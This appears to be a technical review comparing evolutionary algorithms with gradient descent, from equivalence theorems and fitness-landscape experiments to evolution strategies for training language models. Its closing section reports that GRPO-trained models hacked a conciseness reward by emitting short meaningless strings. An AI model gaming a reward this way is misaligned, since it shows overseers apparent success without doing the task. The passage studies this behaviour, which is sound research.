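Simpler evolutionary algorithms accept or reject each mutation, without averaging. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that such an algorithm also follows the gradient on average if its mutations are small enough. Their algorithm holds one network, adds normal noise of size σ to every weight, and keeps the mutant if the loss L, the error that training is meant to reduce, is no higher than before.

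For a very small mutation, the loss surface around the network is almost a tilted plane, so only the part of the mutation along the gradient affects the loss. Half of all mutations go downhill, and the algorithm accepts those. If each rejected mutation counts as a move of zero, the average downhill move is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Sideways moves are equally likely in opposite directions and average to zero, so the average change points straight down the gradient. Its length does not depend on the steepness, so the algorithm corresponds to gradient descent with steps of fixed length.

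Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a rule that accepts some harmful mutations, with probability e^(−βΔL) for an increase of ΔL in the loss. This rule rejects more uphill moves where the loss surface is steeper, so on average it matches ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Neither result requires a population or depends on the network's architecture, but both are exact only as σ approaches zero.

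The averages in these theorems are over independent runs. In one test, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. The average parameters of 100 evolutionary runs were almost identical to those that gradient descent produced, while individual runs scattered around them. Under the rule that accepts some harmful mutations, single runs of another network looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs resembled it. With larger mutations, the correspondence no longer held.

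A single run can vary this much because each step is mostly random. With d parameters, a step moves the network about 0.4σ downhill on average and about √(d/2) × σ in random directions (61σ for the 7,489-parameter network). The total downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the random movement grows only with the square root because random moves partly cancel. If the gradient stayed constant, the two would be equal after πd steps, or about 23,500 for this network.

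In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) considered algorithms that try a population of mutations and keep the best. They proved that, as the steps shrink and the population grows without limit, the update approaches that of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates slopes from samples of the training data. Their formula for the chance that a random direction lies close to the gradient suggests that the population would have to be very large. With only 100 parameters, a random direction falls within 60 degrees of the gradient about once in 20 million tries. In a large network, no realistic population will contain a mutation that close to the gradient, so progress has to come from small biases in the right direction that accumulate over many steps.

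These proofs cover mutation and selection on a smooth loss. Whitelam and colleagues note that algorithms that use interacting populations or mutate a network's structure do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

### The cost of having many parameters

An ES faces the same difficulty when it averages N variants of a model with d parameters. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the update into a part along the true gradient and a part perpendicular to it. On a tilted plane, a variant's score depends only on how far its noise points up the slope. Weighting the noise by the score therefore adds one unit along the gradient on average, whatever N is. The other d − 1 directions receive random contributions, and averaging over N variants reduces their combined length to √((d−1)/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient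 is then about

1/√(1 + (d−1)/N) ≈ √(N/d)

when d is much larger than N. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

For 30 variants and 3 billion parameters, the cosine is √(30/3,000,000,000) = 0.0001, an angle of 89.994 degrees. Each unit of useful movement comes with about 10,000 units of random movement. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about a billion variants per update. Yet *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports large gains from using an ES to train language models of this size.

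Such training can work because random movement does not always raise the loss. On a tilted plane, moving sideways leaves the loss unchanged. Sideways movement raises the loss only where the surface curves upwards. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) uses the Hessian to measure this curvature. The Hessian is the table of the loss function's second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the parameters change. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are parameters.

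The effective rank of the Hessian is the sum of these curvatures divided by the largest of them. If a hundred directions all have curvature 1, the effective rank is 100. If one has curvature 1 and the other ninety-nine have 0.01, the effective rank is 1.99, even though the number of parameters is the same.

Whitelam calculated how effective rank affects the algorithm that accepts a mutation if the loss does not rise. Write |∇L| for the length of the gradient and tr H for the sum of the curvatures. Each step lowers the loss by σ|∇L|/√(2π) on average through the downhill movement, and raises it by σ² × tr H/4 through the random movement. Small mutations make little progress, and large ones lose it to curvature. At the best value of σ, the net fall per step is |∇L|²/(2π × tr H). For gradient descent, the largest curvature λmax limits the safe step size, and a step lowers the loss by roughly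 |∇L|²/λmax. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

slowdown = 2π × tr H/λmax

which is 2π times the effective rank. The number of parameters affects the slowdown only through the sum of the curvatures.

Whitelam cites measurements suggesting that in many neural networks the k-th largest curvature is proportional to 1/k^a, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. For a billion parameters, his formula then gives these values:

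| Curvatures | Effective rank | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000,000,000 | about 6 billion |
| a = 0.8 | about 311 | about 1,950 |
| a = 1 | about 21 | about 130 |
| a = 1.3 | about 4 | about 25 |

The first row is close to the classical result for surfaces that curve equally in all directions. That result led many people to think that evolution could not handle large networks. The other rows are much more encouraging, but they are estimates. Whitelam calls his derivation a scaling argument because it assumes that the Hessian stays fixed and has only positive curvatures. Real networks can violate both assumptions. His simulations of the slowdown agree with the formula, but he ran them on surfaces built to satisfy the assumptions. The formula also assumes the best mutation size, which changes during the search.

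Larger populations bring diminishing returns. If the parent produces M offspring and the best one replaces it, the step per generation grows only as √(ln M) for large M. A hundred offspring move the search about six times as far as one does, but require a hundred times as many evaluations. A single offspring is therefore the most computationally efficient choice unless the evaluations can run in parallel.

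Dailey and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the ES. The loss from random movement is proportional to tr H/N, so more variants reduce it. They do not increase the expected movement along the gradient, however, so further variants add little once the loss from curvature is small. Dailey and colleagues also explain how an ES can improve a model when every variant scores worse than the parent. In many dimensions, random changes of the same σ have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by similar amounts. If the parent scores 100 and two variants score 94 and 96, subtracting the variants' average leaves −1 and +1. The ES then moves away from the first variant and towards the second, and a short enough step in that direction can raise the score above 100.

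Other work supports the idea that few directions matter when adapting a language model to a task. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes earlier findings that such training often succeeds within a small random subset of directions, and that in one case, changing 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. These findings are consistent with a low effective rank but do not measure it.

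The random movement may still do harm. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats it as a defect, because repeated steps in irrelevant directions can take a model far from where it started. In the example with 3 billion parameters, 500 updates with a constant gradient would produce 500 units of useful movement and about 224,000 units of random movement. *Hyper-ES* instead searches a much smaller space, built from directions already known to lower the loss. The theory of effective rank does not settle whether the random movement is harmful, because it concerns only the training loss. Movement that barely changes that loss may greatly change some other ability of the model.

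### Two modules that must agree

Evolution can differ from gradient descent in more than speed, though the equivalence theorems might suggest otherwise. A common example is a network with two redundant modules, where the rest of the network works only if both modules give the same output. A mutation that changes one module makes the outputs differ, so selection removes it, whereas gradient descent can change both modules together.

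Let one number stand for each module, a and b, and let the loss be

L = (a² + b²)/2 + 100(a − b)²

The first term falls as the numbers approach zero, and the second penalises any difference between them. At a = b = 1 the loss is 1. The slope with respect to a is a + 200(a − b), which is 1 when the modules agree, and the slope with respect to b is also 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.9, 0.9) and lowers the loss to 0.81. Changing a alone to 0.9 gives

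L = (0.81 + 1)/2 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.905

and the algorithm rejects the mutation.

The algorithm accepts mutations that are small enough to lower the loss. If a falls by δ while b stays at 1, the loss becomes 1 − δ + 100.5δ², which is below 1 when δ is less than 1/100.5, or about 0.00995. Lowering a to 0.995 gives a loss of about 0.9975. Lowering b to 0.995 then gives about 0.9900, and the modules match again. Twenty such pairs of mutations bring both numbers to 0.9, which gradient descent reached in a single step.

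This agrees with the theorems, which apply only to small mutations. Whitelam requires |∇L| to be much larger than σ × λmax. In this example the gradient has length 1.41, and the curvature is 1 in the direction that moves the modules together and 401 in the direction that moves them apart. So σ must be much smaller than 0.0035, and a mutation of 0.1 is far too large. When mutations are small enough to meet the condition, evolution can change redundant modules just as gradient descent does, though more slowly. When they are too large, the surface curves so much over the length of a mutation that its slope at the starting point no longer predicts which mutations will succeed.

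The single step of 0.1 also makes gradient descent look better than it is, because it depends on the modules being exactly equal. If they start at 1.001 and 0.999, the same learning rate takes them to about 0.861 and 0.939, and the loss rises from 1.0004 to about 1.42. The difference between the modules keeps growing with further steps. Gradient descent is stable here only if the learning rate is below 2/401, or about 0.005, so the strong curvature forces both methods to take small steps. Gradient descent still has the advantage that each step moves both modules in the right direction.

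Mutating both modules at once helps in this small example. If the algorithm adds normal noise of size 0.1 to each number, about one mutant in twelve has a lower loss than its parent. It helps much less when the modules are large. With ten such pairs of numbers, the same noise makes the modules disagree, which adds about 20 to the loss on average, while a favourable move typically lowers it by about 0.45. Changing the encoding works better. If the genome stores one number and the program builds both modules from it, the loss is the square of that number, and a mutation from 1 to 0.9 lowers it to 0.81.

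Some genomes have no sufficiently small mutations. In a bit string, changing both modules may require two particular bits to flip together, as in the Jump functions with k = 2. The theorems would not apply if the slightest disagreement between the modules ruined the output, because the loss would be discontinuous. Gradient descent would also lose its guarantee, because a function has no gradient at a discontinuity.

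The condition also fails where the gradient is close to zero, and evolution can have the advantage there. For example, the loss L = x² − y² has zero slope with respect to y at the point (1, 0), so gradient descent moves along the x axis to (0, 0) and stops. This is a saddle point, where the surface curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. A small mutation in y lowers the loss and lets the search continue. Xue, Qian and colleagues combined the two methods in *Evolutionary Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization*, using gradients for most steps and mutating only near saddle points. If one mutated candidate fails to escape with probability q, a population of N fails with probability q^N, because the algorithm can replace the failed candidates with copies of a successful one. They proved that this method is more reliable than running the same number of separate searches.

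### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

A different theory compares the behaviours that evolution and learning in general can produce in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) wanted to determine which biological mechanisms could evolve in realistic populations over realistic periods. He proposed that evolution is a form of learning from examples with unusually limited feedback.

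In his model, an organism responds to each condition x with +1 or −1, according to a rule r(x), and an ideal rule f(x) gives the correct response. The organism's performance is the average of r(x) × f(x) over the conditions it meets, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that responds at random scores about 0. If an organism meets four conditions equally often and responds correctly to three, its performance is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants, and selection chooses among them by performance. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process reliably comes close to any rule in the class, with a population size and number of generations that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

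An ordinary learner sees individual conditions with their correct responses, while selection uses only average performance. Vitaly Feldman compared evolution with learning by correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner chooses a function φ(x) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the approximate average of φ(x) × f(x), where f(x) is the correct response to condition x. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states his two theorems from 2008, which together prove that a class of rules is evolvable if and only if a learner can efficiently learn it from such queries. The "only if" direction is straightforward, because an organism's performance is an average of this kind. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal rules that change slowly.

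In the opposite direction, the theorem converts a learning method into an evolutionary algorithm by designing a suitable mutation procedure. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) defines mutation in this theory as a randomised algorithm that turns one rule into another, so the procedure may be nothing like random copying errors in DNA. The theorem proves that some form of mutation and selection would work, but not that any particular genome has that form.

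The theory identifies tasks that selection cannot manage. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the ideal response depends on whether an odd number of switches in some unknown group are on. The rules for two different groups agree on exactly half of all settings, so a rule based on the wrong group has a performance of 0, even if that group differs from the right one by a single switch. Other kinds of rules hardly help, because none can have a correlation above 0.01 with the rules for more than 10,000 of the 2^100 possible groups. A learner that sees individual examples can treat each as an equation about the unknown group, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for it. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) lists some rules that are evolvable when the distribution of conditions is fixed, including those that require several conditions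 to hold at once.

Gradient descent often works under a similar restriction. If a network's output is h(x) and its loss is the average of (h(x) − f(x))²/2, the slope with respect to a weight w is

E[h(x)·∂h/∂w] − E[f(x)·∂h/∂w]

Only the second term involves the ideal rule, and it is a correlational query with φ proportional to ∂h/∂w. Gradient descent that uses approximate averages over all conditions therefore also fails on the hidden group of switches, although a version that processes single examples can obtain more information. Valiant's definition allows any amount of computation that grows polynomially, including an amount proportional to the number of weights, so it does not reflect the advantage of calculating all the slopes at once. For a network with 3 billion weights, a factor of that size could determine whether training is practical.

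## Computer experiments on how complex solutions evolve

The building-block hypothesis predicts that crossover will work best where good short pieces of a string join into better long ones. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) proposed testing this on scoring rules with that structure. Because the experimenters would know every useful piece in advance, they could follow each one through a run and see where the search stalled.

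### The Royal Road functions

The simplest of these functions, R1, scores strings of 64 bits. It divides each string into eight blocks of eight neighbouring bits and gives 8 points for each block that contains only 1s, so the best score is 64. Crossover ought to do well here because it can join finished blocks from different parents. A method that changes one bit at a time ought to do badly because the score doesn't rise until all eight bits of a block are right.

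Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which keep a single string and flip one bit at a time. The steepest-ascent climber tests every flip and takes the best. The next-ascent climber takes the first flip that raises the score. Both start again from a new random string when no flip helps. The random-mutation climber flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

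| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | never found it within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climber | never found it within 256,000 |

The averages cover 200 runs. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the random-mutation climber beat the other two because it accepts flips that leave the score unchanged. Turning a block's fourth bit into a 1 is usually such a flip, so the stricter climbers reject it. The random-mutation climber accepts it and keeps flipping bits until the block happens to be complete. After that, any flip inside the block lowers the score, so the climber rejects it and the block stays intact.

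The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its first block before any other string does, and its second block reads 01101001. Selection copies whole strings, so the four 0s in the second block spread together with the eight 1s in the first. Once descendants of this string fill the population, nearly every string has 0s in the same four places. Only mutation can then restore the missing 1s, and there is no reward until all four are in place. Bits close to a finished block are the most likely to hitchhike, because crossover seldom separates neighbours.

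To find out how fast recombination could be without this problem, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised genetic algorithm. It already knows which blocks matter. It draws a new random string each time and copies any newly finished block into a saved string. For N blocks of K bits, it needs about

2^K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

evaluations, or roughly 700 for R1. The real genetic algorithm took nearly 90 times as many. The random-mutation climber takes about N times as long as the idealised algorithm, because it wastes flips on blocks it has already finished. When seven of the eight blocks are complete, seven flips in eight land on them. The analysis predicts 6,549 evaluations for the climber, close to the number measured. Nobody could use the idealised algorithm on a real problem, since it has to know the useful pieces beforehand.

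The genetic algorithm did better than the hill climber on a later function, R4, reversing the earlier result. R4 has 16 blocks in 128 bits and scores a string by the highest level it has reached: 1.2 for any finished block, 1.4 for a finished pair of neighbouring blocks, and 1.6 for a finished group of four. The small differences in score slow the spread of any one string through the population. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight blocks within a million evaluations.

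The R4 results support crossover less strongly than these figures suggest. On R4, a second finished block adds nothing to the score unless it forms a pair with the first, so the hill climber can destroy one of two unpaired blocks without lowering its score. On R1 it would have kept both. The experimenters, who called the results preliminary, also changed the population, the crossover method and the length of the string, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

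### Digital organisms and the hardest logic function

Avida is a software system for studying self-copying programs. Many different genomes in Avida can do the same job, whereas R1 has one best string and one set of useful pieces. Each program, or digital organism, has its own genome, which is a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. The organism runs its genome and copies it with occasional errors, and each newborn replaces an existing organism. Running instructions uses energy. An organism that outputs the right answer to a logic problem receives energy faster, so it copies itself sooner.

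*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in Avida on how a function called EQU evolves. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move data. The two simplest of the nine logic functions doubled an organism's energy supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism that got even one bit wrong received no reward.

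Every population began as 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could perform no logic functions. The ancestor's genome had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. The experimenters varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
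| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested about 21 million genotypes each on average, against 12 million where all functions earned energy, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. All fifty could have failed by bad luck, but that would happen less than one time in twenty if the true success rate were 6% or more. Selection did not guide these populations towards EQU, just as it does not guide a search towards the single high-scoring string in the runtime proofs.

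The middle row covers 36 reward schemes with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once under every scheme. So no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. The fall from 46% to 34% is small enough to be due to chance.

Because the computer recorded every ancestor, the researchers could see what the simpler functions had contributed. In the population they studied most closely, they took the first organism that performed EQU and replaced its 60 instructions one at a time with a blank. Blanking any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. The organism differed from its parent by a single mutation, which could produce a function with 35 necessary parts because selection had already preserved most of them for their role in simpler functions.

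The same line of descent contains 111 steps up to the appearance of EQU, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have spread by hitchhiking with a useful one. But the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever carried that genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the organism that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU, which showed that the harmful mutation was a necessary part of that route.

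Lenski and colleagues repeated this check in all 23 successful populations. In five of them, the last mutation before EQU was harmful, and in three of those, EQU depended on it. This shows that evolution can cross a valley in the fitness landscape. It doesn't show how often, because the check covered only the step before EQU, and a route through a harmful mutation might have had a harmless alternative. The organisms also reproduced asexually, which, as the researchers point out, lets two mutations that are harmful separately but useful in combination stay together. Recombination could separate them.

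The paper anticipates the complaint that its design "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions on which EQU could build, and replies that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediates. The reply is fair if the question is whether Darwin's explanation of complex organs can work, but it is less useful to an engineer. The researchers chose eight simpler functions that share parts with EQU, and their results don't show how many practical problems have a similar series of intermediates.

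### Rewarding new behaviour

A designer who does not know which intermediate steps are useful will usually reward closeness to the final result, which can get the search stuck. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced a method called novelty search in 2008, demonstrated this with simulated robots in mazes. A neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the exit, and the robot had to move away from the exit to get out.

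One version of the experiment scored each robot by the straight-line distance from its final position to the exit. A second ignored the exit and scored novelty, defined as the average squared distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots. These other robots came from both the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. A third version scored robots at random. All three used the same neuroevolution method, NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

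| What earned a high score | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ending near the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Searches that rewarded novelty solved the easier maze in about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for searches that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the harder maze, rewarding closeness did no better than assigning scores at random.

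Suppose three robots end up about 1 unit apart in a dead end, 10 units from the exit, and a fourth ends up 60 units from the exit, at the start of the true route. The fourth robot ranks last by closeness to the exit. If novelty is the average squared distance to a robot's two nearest neighbours, each robot in the dead end scores about 1, while the fourth scores at least 2,500 because it is at least 50 units from the others. Selection for novelty therefore copies the fourth robot. As the archive fills with positions along the first stretch of the route, only robots that get further along it score well.

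Novelty search drops the stated objective from the scoring and uses it only to decide when to stop. It still selects robots by a criterion, the novelty of their final positions, which Lehman and Stanley chose with the task in mind, since final position is what matters in a maze. The maze's outer walls also helped by limiting where a robot could end up, so robots soon ran out of new places they could reach without learning to steer. When the experimenters opened the outer walls, robots could score as novel by driving off into empty space in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

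How well the search worked depended less on how detailed the measure of behaviour was than on which behaviours it grouped together. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one made little difference. Dividing the maze into 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still usually succeeded. Describing each robot only by its distance from the exit reduced the successes to 11 of 40 runs. A square groups places that are close together, whereas a distance groups every place on a circle around the exit, including points in a dead end and on the true route.

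The gap between 39 successes and 3 is also partly due to how badly straight-line distance suits this maze. Scoring the distance left along the route would have removed the trap, but a designer would need to know the route to calculate it. The difference was smaller in a walking task. Two-legged robots evolved for novelty walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots evolved to walk far, over 50 runs of each. Over 40% of the runs that rewarded distance got stuck on gaits of fewer than four steps, which carried the robot only a little way forward.

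Novelty search does not select for refinements to a solution it has already found, because it rewards a slightly better walker only if that walker moves differently. Several researchers have therefore combined novelty with performance.

### Keeping an archive of the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple way to do this, which they call MAP-Elites. For a robot that should be fast, it works as follows:

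1. The designer chooses a performance measure (speed) and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. Dividing the range of each feature into intervals gives a grid of cells.
2. The program generates random genomes, measures each robot's speed, height and weight, and puts it in the matching cell. If several robots belong in one cell, only the fastest stays.
3. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of its genome by mutation, crossover or both.
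4. It measures the new robot and finds the cell that matches its features. The new robot goes in if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the occupant. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of time or meets some other stopping rule.

A heavy robot competes only with robots of about the same height and weight, so a fast, light one cannot displace it. This also limits the kind of takeover that spoiled the Royal Road runs, because exact copies of a genome all belong in the same cell.

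In the main test, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that look at an eight-pixel image and decide whether both halves contain certain patterns. The grid's two features were a network's total connection cost and how far the network divides into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and an earlier method that combines novelty with local competition. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites did better on every measure, including the share of cells filled and the quality of the single best network (p < 0.0000001). The last result is surprising because the ordinary algorithm used all its evaluations to search for one good network. Mouret and Clune suggest that MAP-Elites still found a better one because the task is deceptive, like the harder maze.

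Their second test had more mixed results. They evolved simulated soft robots built from small cubes of muscle, tissue and stiff "bone", and scored them on speed. MAP-Elites again filled far more of the grid, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than those of the other methods. In the cells it filled, its robots were further below the best known for that cell, presumably because it had spread its evaluations over many more cells. Only 20 runs had finished across the three methods, too few to rule out a moderate difference in top speed. Mouret and Clune called all their data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments. The maps also showed a strip of fast robots one cube thick, whose speed came from a quirk of the simulator.

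The family trees of the networks help explain why an archive can find good solutions. Most parents came from a nearby part of the grid, and none of those sampled came from more than halfway across. Over many generations, however, the lines of descent passed through very different regions. A network with a low connection cost might have had ancestors with a high one, which a search restricted to low-cost networks would have discarded. In a separate experiment in the paper, MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than independent searches devoted to one cell at a time, which supports this explanation.

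MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm. According to *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026), such algorithms aim to find a collection of good solutions that behave differently, instead of one best solution. Researchers have since moved well beyond small robots. *DéjàQ* (2026), for example, uses MAP-Elites to evolve questions for training a language model.

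The designer still has to decide which differences count. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a variant that also needs a test of whether a robot has succeeded at its task. It describes choosing the success test, performance measure and behavioural features as the main difficulty, which requires expert input. Adding features also multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and ten features give 10 billion. Using fewer, larger cells avoids this, but according to *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), grid-based methods still have difficulty searching effectively inside large cells with many dimensions. MAP-Elites also cannot add a new kind of cell during a run, while in nature organisms create niches for one another, as beavers do when they build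 dams.

### What lets function accumulate

The gap between one reward and the next has the largest effect on how long blind variation takes. According to the formula for the random-mutation climber, finding the best 64-bit string takes about 6,500 evaluations with eight blocks of eight bits, over half a million with four blocks of 16 bits, and more than 10^19 with a single block of 64 bits. The best string is the same in each case, and only the number of rewarded steps changes.

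Each rewarded step must also produce something the next step can use. In Avida, EQU reused instructions that simpler functions needed. In the harder maze, a robot that had learned to reach the dead end was closer to the exit by the designer's measure, but it had to give up that position to make progress.

A problem is easier when many routes lead to a solution. The 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach it, through different combinations of simpler functions. The mutations that finally produced it included insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. Nearly half the populations reached EQU, even though any particular route was extremely unlikely.

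The search procedure must also keep some candidates that are not yet improvements. The Royal Road climbers that rejected equal scores never finished, and some Avida lineages had to get temporarily worse before they could improve. Accepting every candidate would be no better, as the random scores in the maze showed. A larger population, slower selection or an archive gives such candidates more time to produce a useful descendant, but it also uses evaluations on many that never will.

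## Experiments that train the same network by evolution and by gradients

To compare evolution with gradient descent fairly, researchers start both from the same network and score both by the same rule. They have done this with language models of up to eight billion parameters. Some have also looked at how the trained networks differ when their scores are similar.

The work goes back to 2017, when Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy (ES) to train networks for simulated control tasks and games. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, their ES did about as well as reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a network from rewards. That year, Such and colleagues also got encouraging results from a genetic algorithm without crossover, on networks of up to about four million parameters. The ES experiments of that period used populations of 10,000 or more.

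Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained networks of nearly 167,000 parameters, some with an evolution strategy (ES) and others with a method that estimates the slope of the score at a single point by nudging the parameters slightly. The ES networks were more robust when the researchers disturbed their weights. Theory predicts this, because an ES raises the average score across nearby parameter settings. The robustness applies to the score used in training and need not extend to the network's other abilities.

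### Two ways to learn from a reward

A language model writes an answer by drawing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate how well the model will do, then raises the tokens' probabilities if the result is better than the estimate and lowers them if it is worse. It also limits the size of each update.

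Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and compares several answers to the same question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets a value of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's value, so GRPO does not identify which tokens made an answer right. Backpropagation still calculates how each weight should change to make those tokens more or less probable.

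An ES doesn't need this calculation either. In each round, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* scores 30 copies of the model on the training questions, each with different random noise added to all its weights. Every copy picks its most probable token at each step, so any difference in score comes from the weights. Because the method never runs backpropagation, it needs little more memory than running the model does.

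### Scores on the same tasks

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The researchers compared their ES with PPO, two implementations of GRPO, and a variant called Dr. GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Best run of first GRPO implementation | Best of all reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
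| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 54.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The ES did best on all seven models using the same settings throughout, even though the researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run. But the size of its lead depends heavily on which reinforcement learning method and implementation it is compared with. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it led the first GRPO implementation by 28 points and Dr. GRPO by about 17. On the smallest model, the second implementation raised GRPO's score from 0.5% to 13.0%, which removed most of the gap.

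The other results are less decisive. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* describes its ES only as competitive with the best reinforcement learning models on standard mathematics tests. Those models came from other groups, and one was trained on different data. The ES also raised a model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, but the paper reports no reinforcement learning result for comparison.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES code but got a different ranking. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, their ES result of 15.2% is close to the 16.8% reported above, but their GRPO run reached 37.6%, more than double any reinforcement learning result that the earlier paper reports for that model. They suggest that differences in GRPO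 code, settings or evaluation might explain the discrepancy.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four separate tasks. With 300 ES steps per task, the ES beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. With 100 steps, it beat GRPO on three and lost on the fourth. Together, these experiments show that an ES with a population of 30 can train a language model about as well as GRPO. They don't show that the ES is better, because the choice of GRPO implementation can change the result by more than the usual gap between the methods.

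The small population is less puzzling if only a few directions in weight space affect the score much, as the theory of effective rank suggests. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested different population sizes on school mathematics problems. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by about 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with three billion. They conclude that larger models need smaller populations. But the larger model's reward was already about 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for the smaller model, which left less room for population size to make a difference.

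### The conciseness test

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* also claims that an ES is less prone to reward hacking, its term for specification gaming. The evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-7B to give shorter answers, using a reward that depended on conciseness and did not directly measure whether the answers were good.

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four runs per setting, excluding runs in which the model hacked the reward.

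| Method | Penalty strength | Conciseness reward | KL divergence | Any hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
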